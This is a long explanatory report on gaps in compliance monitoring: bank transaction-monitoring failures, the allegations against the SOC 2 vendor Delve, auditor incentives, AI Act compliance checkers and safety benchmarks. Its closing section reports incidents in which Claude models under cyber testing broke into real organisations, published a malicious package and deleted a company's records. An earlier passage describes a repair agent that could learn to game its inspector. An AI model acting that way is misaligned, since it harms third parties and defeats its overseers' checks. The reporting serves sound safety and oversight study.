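| Rules never updated | TD applied limits for wire transfers to Zelle | Planted cases, and samples from below the alert threshold |
| Code that failed silently | Commonwealth Bank's search ignored a new transaction code | Frequent comparison of reports with deposits |

Starling belongs in two rows because its setting was both a technical fault and a risk Starling had accepted. The difference between a fault and an accepted risk affects who can find the gap. An engineer looking for errors in TD's software would not have counted the missing cheques as one, because the software was leaving them out as instructed.

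### How to find the gaps

The most productive check is a reconciliation. The bank counts the transactions in its business ledger, which it needs to keep accurate for its own purposes, and compares them with the transactions that the tool handled. It should do this separately for each channel, as Commonwealth Bank's figures illustrate. The late reports were about 95% of the large cash deposits made through the machines, so there were about 56,300 such deposits (53,506 / 0.95). The bank filed about 2.3 million cash reports in all for the period. Assuming that the other channels missed nothing, the reconciliation would have looked like this:

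| Channel | Large cash transactions in the ledger | Reported on time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit machines | 56,300 | 2,800 | 5% |
| All other channels | 2,243,700 | 2,243,700 | 100% |
| Whole bank | 2,300,000 | 2,246,500 | 97.7% |

The row for deposit machines rules out delays as the cause of the missing 2.3%, though a manager who saw only the total might blame them. Splitting that row by transaction code would then reveal the cause, because none of the deposits with the new code had produced a report.

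Commonwealth Bank introduced this kind of matching in September 2017, two years after it learned of the fault. Staff did it by hand and reported the results weekly. The main work is linking systems that use different formats and record the same transaction at different times, then investigating mismatches that turn out to be harmless. Comparing daily totals takes less work than matching individual records, but a missing transaction and a duplicate will cancel out. A company that uses AI could start by comparing the number of model calls on its cloud provider's bill with the number its governance platform logged.

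Reconciliation fails when the ledger and the tool share the same incomplete source, or when the bank exempts a source from the comparison, as JPMorgan did. It also doesn't test what happens once the data arrives. TD's 564 reports on Sze's cash would have matched the ledger, even though they didn't name him as the person making the deposits.

Seeded tests can catch some of these faults, because a planted violation has to travel from the data feed to the alert. At Starling, giving a dummy customer one name picked at random from the sanctions list would have had a 98.7% chance of exposing the fault, though a tester who chose a famous London resident might have hit one of the 39 names that worked. Such tests are cheap, but staff must keep the planted cases out of real reports to the authorities. The tests reveal only the failures the tester thinks to look for, and the bank has to repeat them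 after every change. Commonwealth Bank tested its cash reporting when it launched the machines, but the reporting worked for only about six months.

Analysts can check whether a threshold is too high by investigating a random sample of customers who fall just below it. Suppose there are 20,000 such customers in a month, and 6 of the 300 sampled warrant a suspicious activity report. That is 2%, which implies about 400 missed customers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 150 to 860. The sample takes 150 hours at half an hour per customer. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these customers but also produce more false positives.

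TD tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 rules between 2018 and 2022. Yet while discussing another bank's punishment for dropping such tests, a senior compliance executive had told an oversight committee that TD did them for every rule. Even a bank that runs these tests can miss rare cases, because a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including a kind of case that occurs once in 10,000 customers. Transactions that never reached the tool can't appear in the sample at all, so the bank should draw a second sample from the types of transaction the tool excludes.

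A log of changes to scope would have helped with TD's cash rules. If it had recorded who switched them off and a date for turning them back on, someone would have had to explain each year why they were still off. A log limited to the reporting software would not have helped Commonwealth Bank, because the harmful change came from people fixing a message in online banking. The OCC's *Consent Order* against JPMorgan addresses this kind of problem by requiring the bank to assess how a change to one system might affect the systems that supply it with data or depend on it. These assessments slow down ordinary software changes and do not catch a feed that was wrong from the first day.

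The bank should also report a coverage figure for each channel, by count and by value. This takes almost no extra work once the reconciliation exists. Coverage needs a careful definition because managers will want the figure to be high. A transaction should count as covered only if at least one rule could realistically have raised an alert about it. Otherwise TD could have counted all its Zelle payments from August 2020 as covered.

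Checking every payment is not always worth the work. When Starling reviewed about 4 million past payments for sanctions breaches, the software raised 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments, and the review took 16 months. A bank can reasonably leave out low-risk payments if it records why and sets a date to reconsider.

At TD, publishing a coverage figure would probably have helped more than any of the tests, because staff had been pointing out the largest gap since 2012. Executives could tell the OCC that they monitored Zelle without literally lying, but they would have found it harder to defend a quarterly report showing that the bank monitored 8% of all its transactions by number and 26% by value.

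## Checking who vouches for the evidence: automated certification

The TD Bank executives who told the OCC about Zelle knew far more about their software than the OCC did. A company that hands its data to a software supplier is in a weaker position than the OCC because it has no examiners to send. It usually relies on a SOC 2 report, an accountant's assessment of the supplier's controls. In 2026, a dispute over the start-up Delve raised the question of whether the auditors behind hundreds of these reports had examined anything.

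### How an accountant produces a SOC 2 report

In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, stresses that a SOC 2 report is a licensed accountant's opinion rather than a certificate, with the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. The opinion can cover some or all of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two suppliers can both "have a SOC 2" even though their auditors examined different things.

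The supplier describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor then decides how to test each control, tests it, and writes up the results and an overall opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

Suppose one control requires the company to cancel a departing employee's access within a day. An auditor working by hand would ask for a list of leavers, pick perhaps 25 and ask for a screenshot of each cancelled account. Compliance software can connect to the payroll and login systems, compare them for every leaver and show the result on a dashboard. It also supplies template policies and fills in much of the supplier's paperwork. Accountants quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*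 welcome the automatic collection of evidence, which reduces the need for screenshots.

The auditor still has to judge whether one day is fast enough, whether three late cancellations matter and whether the software covered everyone. If the company pays its contractors through an agency, they won't appear in the payroll system. The dashboard will show that the company cancelled every leaver's access on time, even though former contractors can still log in. This is a coverage gap like those at the banks, and the auditor is supposed to find it. According to Maner Costerisan's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles*, the AICPA warned in December 2022 that some auditors might rely on a tool's information without testing whether it was complete and accurate.

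Most software vendors are not accounting firms and can't sign the opinion, so some have built networks of small accounting firms that do. Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* cites an earlier AICPA observation that some audit providers listed on vendors' websites did not appear to be licensed. In February 2026, a month before the Delve allegations became public, a director at the audit firm Schellman complained that some firms' reports were identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, but the problem was evidently already known.

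### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. It promised to use AI to get companies through audits in days, joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and raised $32 million in July 2025. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) puts Delve's valuation at $300 million.

In late December 2025 an unknown sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, saying that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was public and that Delve had written the reports itself. In March 2026 an anonymous group of clients published an analysis of the leaked files. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of selling "fake compliance". The table compares the main allegations with the company's position, taken from the chief executive's email to clients and from IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

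| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's position |
|---|---|---|
| The leak | Hundreds of confidential client reports were open to the public | Admits that human error exposed a document with links to draft reports |
| Audit conclusions | Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before clients supplied their details | Denies it, and says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions |
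| Evidence | Delve supplied invented board minutes and ready-made risk assessments | Denies it, and says that these were standard templates |
| Choice of auditor | More than 99% of recent clients went to one of two audit firms | Disputes it, and says that clients can choose and that its audit firms are widely used |

The only admission in the table concerns the leak. In late May 2026, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still described the allegations as unproven.

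The group DeepDelver searched 494 SOC 2 reports for one stock sentence about endpoint security (protection for laptops and similar devices) and found it in 493 of them. Most accounts repeat a broader claim, that 493 of the reports were nearly identical. The shared sentence alone is weak evidence of fraud, because clients of one vendor may well buy the same security product and describe it in the vendor's words.

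The test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, and according to DeepDelver all 259 gave the same results in the same words. Each said that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and each left the same verb out of that sentence. Each also said that the client had made no significant changes to its key staff or their roles. If 95% of companies make no such change during an audit period, the chance that 259 unrelated companies all made none is 0.95^259, or less than one in 500,000. Even if the share were 99%, the chance would be about 7%.

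DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's favourable opinion, even though the client had not yet supplied a description of its business or a signature. An auditor can sensibly list the tests in advance, but nobody can know the results before running the tests.

Delve's best defence is that these were drafts. If the auditors later examined each client and changed the text where the facts required it, prewriting the conclusions was a bad habit rather than a fraud. The files alone don't show whether this happened, so an investigator would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and ask the audit firms for their working papers, which should show whom the auditors spoke to, which samples they drew and when. The defence fails if the signed reports repeat the drafts word for word and the working papers are empty.

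DeepDelver's account of its own conduct is unflattering, which is a reason to take it seriously. The main author's company bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 and adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. When Delve's software falsely indicated to a prospective customer that the company had done certain security tests, the company kept quiet. Delve's alleged deception would have been much harder without clients who preferred not to check its work.

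### What has happened since

On 4 April 2026 Delve's founders posted a video apologising for the inconvenience and promising free new audits and a new network of auditors, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. They also accused a "malicious actor" of buying their product under false pretences to take internal data. Even if that is true, it would not make the leaked reports less genuine. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and treats the allegations against Delve as fact.

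Investors reacted within weeks. Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split. Insight Partners, which led the $32 million round, deleted posts about its investment and later restored the main one. Neither step establishes wrongdoing, since an accelerator can drop a company just because it has become an embarrassment.

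Some of Delve's customers have started again with other firms. LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to AI models, left Delve after malware got into the open-source version of its product. TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reports that it moved to Vanta, a competitor, and would pick its own auditor. Context AI also moved to Vanta and hired a separate audit firm to examine it again, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*.

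At least one lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models, names Delve as a defendant. Intruders took several terabytes of Mercor's data. *Mercor Data Breach*, a notice from Hausfeld, a law firm that has sued over the breach, describes it as reportedly linked to a weakness involving LiteLLM. Even if the court accepts everything DeepDelver alleges, the plaintiffs may struggle to show that an honest audit would have kept the malware out, because companies with genuine SOC 2 reports suffer breaches too.

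The AICPA says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It can discipline its members and refer unlicensed firms to state accountancy boards, but it has no authority over the vendor.

Automated certification has also changed how accountants check one another. Firms that sign SOC 2 reports must undergo peer review, in which another accountant inspects a selection of their work. In May 2026, the AICPA told reviewers that checking one file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers who see warning signs should compare several reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A firm whose engagements are all the same has not followed professional standards.

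Five reports are enough to catch a firm that copies every report, but too few if it copies only some. A reviewer needs to see at least two copied reports to notice the resemblance, and if a firm copies one report in five, a random sample of five will include two or more only about 26% of the time. The check also works only if the copying is crude. A language model can reword 500 reports overnight and give each one a plausible number of incidents, so reviewers will increasingly need to look at the evidence behind a report as well as its wording.

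New audit firms also get a grace period. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. In that time, a firm could sign many reports while truthfully telling customers that it is enrolled in peer review.

### Who gains from a clean report

Suppose an accounting firm gets 300 clients a year through one software platform and charges each of them $3,000. If it gives one client an unfavorable report, it risks losing that client's $3,000. If the platform's owner then decides that the firm is difficult and sends its clients elsewhere, the firm loses $900,000 a year. This pressure matters even if it only leads an honest auditor to give clients the benefit of the doubt a little more often.

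*SOC engagements*, an April 2026 ethics article in the Journal of Accountancy, lists arrangements with compliance platforms that can compromise an auditor, such as depending on one platform for referrals, accepting deadlines the platform sets, and paying the platform for access to the evidence. Some platforms sell the software and the audit as a package and set the auditor's fee. The AICPA doesn't ban every such relationship, but it expects auditors to put safeguards in place and to withdraw if those aren't enough.

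The client wants a clean report because it needs one to close a sale, and the platform wants one because a record of clean reports attracts more clients. The customer who receives the report ought to challenge it, but DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies never opened it and just ticked a box. The employee who ticks the box also wants the purchase to go through. The people who would lose most from a breach, such as patients whose records the supplier holds, have no part in the transaction and will probably never hear of the report.

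Some buyers read the reports carefully and asked DeepDelver's company for its latest risk assessment and the results of its penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in. The company had no honest answer and lost several deals. Suppliers that expect such questions have a reason to do the tests and assessments, so even a minority of careful buyers can improve the reports that everyone else relies on.

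### What changed when auditors stopped depending on the firms they audited

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state's pollution board. The plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors, as companies do for SOC 2.

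In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants that they ran with the board. About half the plants carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a flat fee from a central pool and sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year they also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

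Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot) in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

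Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the biggest polluters cut the most. The fall was modest, but the trial measured it at the plants themselves, which makes it one of the few experiments to measure a compliance reform's effect on the harm as well as on the reports.

The researchers changed several things together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have little effect without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might produce most of the effect alone. The honest reports also went to an authority that could punish a plant or shut it down. A SOC 2 report goes to a customer who may not read it, in which case making it more truthful would change very little.

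Copying the whole scheme for SOC 2 would require someone, perhaps the AICPA or a group of large buyers, to run the central pool. Rechecking is easier to copy. A second accountant could take 2% of an audit firm's reports, go back to the original logs and repeat some of the tests. Software helps because logs that a platform collected automatically take little work to examine again. An auditor's judgements would be harder to recheck than dust measurements, because two honest auditors can disagree about whether a control suits a company's risks.

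### When software does the testing

One response to unreliable auditors is to let software run the tests. Shops that accept payment cards must follow the card industry's security standard, and many online shops have to pay an approved company to scan their websites for weaknesses. The scan is automatic and follows detailed rules, so there should be less room for favouritism.

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested six commercial scanners on BuggyCart, an online shop they built with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off. None of the scanners fully followed the industry's scanning rules, and scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The researchers then wrote a simple scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, finding that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

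The study found violations but didn't measure whether criminals stole more card numbers from those sites. Scanners may also have improved since 2019. But the test shows that automating a check doesn't remove the incentive problem. A scanning company that wrongly fails a shop will get a complaint from a paying customer. If it wrongly passes the shop, the customer is happy, and probably nobody will discover the mistake unless someone plants flaws to test the scanner.

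Vendors can also exaggerate what their software fixes. accessiBe sells a plug-in that is supposed to make websites usable by people with disabilities. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had falsely claimed the plug-in could make any website comply with the main international accessibility guidelines. According to the commission, the plug-in failed to fix basic elements such as menus, headings, tables and images, and accessiBe presented paid reviews as independent. The company agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making such claims without evidence, and the commission made the order final that April. accessiBe did not admit the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

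A site owner who installed the plug-in could sincerely believe that the site complied, even if a blind customer could tell within a minute that the checkout page didn't work for them. Testing the product with ten blind users would have been inexpensive and a better check than any number of compliance badges.

### Symbolic compliance

Sociologists noticed paper compliance long before anyone automated it. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, Lauren Edelman (1992) studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but did not spell out what employers had to do. Many created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies. These signaled good faith, but an employer could have them without changing whom it hired or promoted. In later work, she argued that judges and regulators gradually came to treat the offices and policies as evidence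 of compliance, so employers had in effect helped define what the law required of them.

Edelman argued that outsiders can't tell from an equal-opportunity office's existence alone whether it affects hiring. She did not claim that such structures were always ineffective. An officer with some authority might change hiring from the inside.

Kenneth Bamberger (2010) applied a related argument to software in *Technologies of Compliance*. Before a program can check whether a legal duty has been met, somebody has to turn the duty into fields, thresholds and scores. Many of these decisions are legal judgements, but programmers make them and they are hidden in the finished product. A manager who sees a green light may not know that someone had to decide what green meant. Bamberger thought the technology had real benefits, and he wanted regulators to take more interest in how vendors design it.

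In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Ari Waldman (2020) found the same pattern among companies that sell privacy compliance tools. Laws such as the EU's data protection regulation impose broad duties, including building privacy into products from the start. Vendors tend to sell what they can automate, such as data inventories, assessment forms and consent records. A client that completes them all may think it has complied with the law, even if its product still collects far more data than it needs.

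If the allegations against Delve are true, the case goes beyond anything these three describe. Edelman's employers did open the offices they showed to the courts, but DeepDelver claims that some clients' board meetings and security exercises never took place. The theory is more useful for explaining why the market didn't notice, since customers already accepted the report as a substitute for the security it describes.

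One weakness of the theory is that almost any compliance programme produces documents, so a sceptic can call every programme symbolic. The theory is useful only if it predicts where certificates will fail and where they will work, and a British scheme is a good test of that.

### A certificate that seems to work

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. The scheme requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an outside assessor marks the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the organisation's computers.

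There is reasonable evidence that the controls work. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such and colleagues, 2019) examined 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet and considered how they would affect the networks of real small firms. The controls fully or partly countered nearly all of them. That result applies to firms that have the controls in place, and it doesn't show how many certified firms do.

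Insurance data comes closer to measuring outcomes. The government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites figures showing that organisations with the controls made 92% fewer insurance claims. Insurers have no obvious reason to record claims that were never made, and companies that lose money have a strong reason to claim. This makes the data better evidence than surveys in which certified firms say they feel safer, which make up much of the rest of the evaluation.

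However, organisations choose whether to get certified, and careful ones are probably more likely to do so. For self-selection to explain the whole difference, uncertified organisations would have to be about 12.5 times as likely to claim for reasons other than the certificate (1 / 0.08), which is a lot to attribute to carefulness. But they may also be larger, work in riskier industries or hold insurance that covers more kinds of loss, and the effects of these differences multiply. The certificate probably goes with a real reduction in successful attacks, though the true effect could easily be half the size. A difference-in-differences study that used similar organisations that applied later as the control group would be a fairer test.

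Cyber Essentials is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that all certificates are symbolic, but it fits the narrower version of the theory fairly well. The employers Edelman studied faced a vague law and could choose how to show that they complied. Under Cyber Essentials, a firm that has not installed a critical update within the scheme's deadline fails that requirement, however well written its policies are.

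### What separates the certificates that track security

Precise requirements help, but the card industry's scanning rules were precise, and the scanners still passed a faulty shop. The problem seems to have been that nobody regularly checked the scanners. Gujarat's limit on dust was also precise, but auditors recorded false numbers until someone began repeating their measurements.

It also matters whether the assessor examines the system or only the company's description of it. The basic Cyber Essentials certificate should be weak by this standard because it relies on a questionnaire. It may do better than expected because the questions cover things a small firm can fix in an afternoon, so answering honestly is not much harder than lying. Comparing insurance claims by holders of the basic certificate with those by similar holders of Cyber Essentials Plus would show how much the hands-on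 test adds.

The Gujarat trial shows why an independent assessor is valuable. But organisations that seek Cyber Essentials also pay their assessors, so paying for one's own audit doesn't make a certificate worthless. The arrangement is probably most dangerous when the requirements leave a lot to judgement, a platform controls the assessors' supply of clients, and nobody repeats the tests. Much of the SOC 2 market meets all three conditions. ISO 42001 certificates for AI management meet at least the first, since the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for a model.

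A buyer can do some of the rechecking alone. IANS, which advises companies on security, suggests that firms randomly pick five to ten of the controls they advertise and confirm that current evidence exists for each. A buyer could pick controls the same way and ask the supplier for the evidence. DeepDelver claims that more than half of the security measures on its company's public page did not exist. If that is right, five random checks would have had at least a 97% chance of finding one that did not exist.

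Smaller lapses are harder to find. If one control in ten is false, five checks miss the problem 59% of the time and ten checks 35% of the time. A buyer who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one false control would need to check 29. For a supplier that will hold medical records or run an AI model that decides on loans, those checks would take perhaps two days, and the buyer should choose the controls without telling the supplier in advance.

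## Checking whether AI governance tools reach the harms that matter

Random checks of a supplier's controls show whether the controls exist, but not whether they are the right ones for the harm the buyer fears. A lender could have every control on its list in place and still run a credit model that rejects applicants it should approve. AI governance tools are supposed to address this by working out what the law requires of a system and testing the system against those requirements. The cheapest tools identify the requirements but do hardly any testing.

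### Free compliance checkers

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 free compliance checkers and counts how many cover each part of the AI Act. Eight of the checkers are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as test results or a model's documentation. One of the questionnaires had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

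| Subject in the AI Act | Checkers that cover it |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk | 10 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 9 |
| Risk management | 5 |
| Data quality | 5 |
| Technical documentation | 5 |
| Human oversight | 5 |
| Logging | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights | 3 |

A developer can say with one click whether a product screens job applicants, but needs evidence to show that the training data resemble the real applicants or that the logs would let someone reconstruct a bad decision. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covers the duties on risk management, data, documentation, logging, oversight or robustness. The two chatbots cover all of these duties, but only by discussing them when asked.

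To compare the advice, Tao and colleagues invented six AI systems, one for each main branch of the law. The systems included software that reads employees' emotions (banned), software that ranks CVs (high-risk) and a spam filter (minimal risk). The team ran all six through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word or phrase signaling doubt or a condition, such as "may". The average ranged from 34% for the most definite checker to 92% for the vaguest, and the European Commission's own checker averaged 83%. Some of this is proper caution, since a lawyer who doesn't know all the facts would hedge too. But the reports often don't separate doubts the user could settle by supplying a fact from conditions the law imposes.

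The researchers found 220 sentences with words like "must", "should" or "need", but only 52 gave a concrete instruction, or about one per report. Most of the others named a duty without giving a step towards meeting it. For example, "You need to follow these transparency obligations" doesn't tell a shop owner what to change on the website. If statements of duties count as useful guidance, the share of the 220 sentences that fall short drops from 76% to 15%. That looser standard is fair for a checker that promises only to classify a system, but a small company without a lawyer would still not know what to do.

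One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then correctly changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. But it might give way just as easily to a developer who objects to a correct answer. In another test, researchers gave the same chatbot an identical prompt while running it on two OpenAI models. It wrongly classified the system as prohibited with GPT-4o, but correctly chose high-risk with GPT-5. Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but a company that relies on the answer still needs to save the conversation and the model's version to be able to explain to an auditor where the classification came from.

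Questionnaires can also misclassify systems. One classified a system as prohibited if the user ticked "real-time biometric identification", although the relevant ban is limited to law enforcement. To continue, a private company with such a system had to tick that it did none of the listed things. None of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent, so a developer who misunderstands a term, or who learns which answers lead to a lower risk class, still gets a professional-looking report.

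Tao and colleagues did not test the paid platforms, so these results don't extend to them. The researchers also did not establish the correct legal answer for every report, because that can depend on facts missing from their short descriptions. Their counts are therefore better evidence of which subjects a checker covers than of whether its advice is right. A buyer could partly address these limits by entering the descriptions of the same six systems into a paid platform during a trial, with a contradiction planted in one description.

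### When a legal duty becomes a benchmark

One of the two technical tools in the study tests the model itself instead of relying only on a user's description. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) turned the six ethical principles in the AI Act into technical requirements, matched those to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and scored 12 language models from 0 to 1. The models are now obsolete, but the exercise shows how much of a legal duty remains when it is converted into benchmarks.

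Some duties do not become technical requirements for the model. The first principle is that people should be able to control and oversee an AI system. The researchers reasonably concluded that it sets no such requirement, because oversight depends on the system and organisation around the model. If a lender gives its reviewers 20 seconds per application and reprimands them for overruling the model, no test of the model will reveal it. Yet the coverage table above lists COMPL-AI as one of the five tools that cover human oversight. Its closest link to the act's article on human oversight is a clause about helping staff interpret a model's output, which it measures by whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy on quiz questions.

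Other duties are checked with tests that every model passes. All of them got a perfect score of 1 on protecting users' privacy because, as Guldimann and colleagues explain, the available tests could not detect memorised personal data in any model. That score could mean that the models had memorised none or that the tests missed it, but it still counts towards the total. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 0.40 on robustness and safety but 0.72 overall, because the overall score is a plain average of five headings. Without the heading that covers privacy and copyright, its average drops to 0.66. A regulator wouldn't average in this way, since good privacy doesn't make up for being easy for an attacker to manipulate.

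The researchers acknowledge these problems and say that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software. The danger is that someone could copy the 0.72 into a compliance file without the explanation.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the risks listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

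That zero is less damning than it looks, because two benchmarks, one on general knowledge and one on social bias, supplied 89% of the questions, and the researchers left out coding benchmarks. Exam questions are also a poor way to find out whether a model would copy itself to another computer. Developers test for that by giving a model tools and watching what it does. But a company that submits only exam-style scores as evidence has not examined these risks.

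Safety benchmarks can be misleading. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats a concern from earlier research that scores on many of them closely follow a model's general ability. If so, a developer could report better safety each year only because its models had become better at answering questions. The review also warns that benchmarks can be gamed once they become targets.

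In 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a research organisation, reviewed 18 AI governance tools from governments and international bodies and found that more than a third recommended or included faulty methods. One example was the US "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from employment law under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply for loans and a lender approves 50% of the men and 41% of the women, the lender passes with a ratio of 0.82, even though 900 fewer women than men get a loan. Whether that gap is justified depends on the applicants' finances, which the rule ignores. The newer studies of compliance checkers and benchmarks focus more on what the tools leave out than on faulty formulas, so they don't show whether vendors have removed such methods.

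A benchmark score is evidence of how a model behaves under test conditions. Suppose a language model does well on multiple-choice questions about social bias, and a lender then uses it to assess loan applications. The model reads postcodes and employment histories, looks up credit records and makes recommendations that busy staff nearly always accept. The test included none of this, so the lender needs to test the whole system, including how staff use its recommendations, on realistic applications and keep checking the decisions afterwards.

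Tests can also miss rare failures that happen many times in wide use. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times has a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-question test without giving one. If it answered a million questions a month, it would give about 100 harmful answers each month.

### From reading documents to repairing systems

PASTA, the tool by Yang and colleagues, evaluates a system's documentation. A user spends about half an hour describing the system on a form, and a language model compares the description with each policy. Checking a system against five policies costs about $3. The researchers compared the tool's scores with legal experts' judgements. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.63 for how seriously a system violated a rule and 0.76 for whether the rule was relevant. Twelve practitioners who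 tried the tool found its reports clear and useful.

That is respectable agreement for $3, but it shows only that the software interprets a description somewhat as an expert would. If the form is out of date, the software and the experts can agree perfectly and both be wrong. A check this cheap could also help trigger a law designed to take effect once software makes compliance affordable, even though the check doesn't examine anyone's conduct.

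Some commercial platforms, including OneTrust, Openlayer and Vanta, examine the system more directly by scanning code or connecting to a company's software. They can detect when a document doesn't match the system, as long as they connect to the right part of it. A model that a team runs outside the connected systems is a coverage gap, like the payments that TD Bank didn't monitor.

Marino and Lane want to go further and have software fix the faults it finds. In their design, an "Inspector" assesses whether an AI system complies and, if it doesn't, identifies the fault and the rule it breaks. (They point out that a single score like COMPL-AI's would be useless for this.) A "Mechanic" then edits the data, code, model or documentation, for example by removing errors from a training set or retraining the model. The two steps repeat until the Inspector finds no fault. The repaired system should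 then be ready to go live automatically, because waiting for a person would lose much of the speed.

This is a blueprint for research, not a tested tool. The Inspector would need complete, current information about a system, including some from outside suppliers that may be careless or dishonest. Marino and Lane acknowledge that verifying such information remotely is an unsolved problem. They consider a wrong finding of compliance the worse mistake, because the Mechanic then doesn't fix the fault.

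Repeating the inspection makes that mistake more likely. Suppose the Inspector wrongly passes a faulty system 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. A Mechanic that makes ten useless repairs, with an inspection after each, has about a 40% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.95^10). The errors wouldn't be independent in practice, but a Mechanic that learns from each failure could find the Inspector's weak spots and pass even more often. If the Inspector relies on documents, the easiest way to pass may be to rewrite them instead of fixing the system.

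A separate set of tests that the Mechanic never sees would help. So would having a regulator or outside auditor run the Inspector. Marino and Lane mention this option but note that an outsider may know too little about the system to tell the Mechanic what to fix.

### A failure with two causes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several detailed accounts of a failure during its own safety testing. Before releasing a model, the company tests its hacking ability by having it break into a simulated network and find hidden text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that models in a test environment built by Anthropic's partner Irregular reached the real internet and broke into the systems of three organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports a fourth incident.

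In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within an hour, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't break into its fictional target. It found a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to stop, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it eventually broke into somebody else's machine.

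One cause was a configuration error. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither company knew. The other cause was how the models used that connection. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue.

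The change of mind rests on experiments that replayed part of an incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays, and a record showing that the company had existed for years made hardly any difference. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

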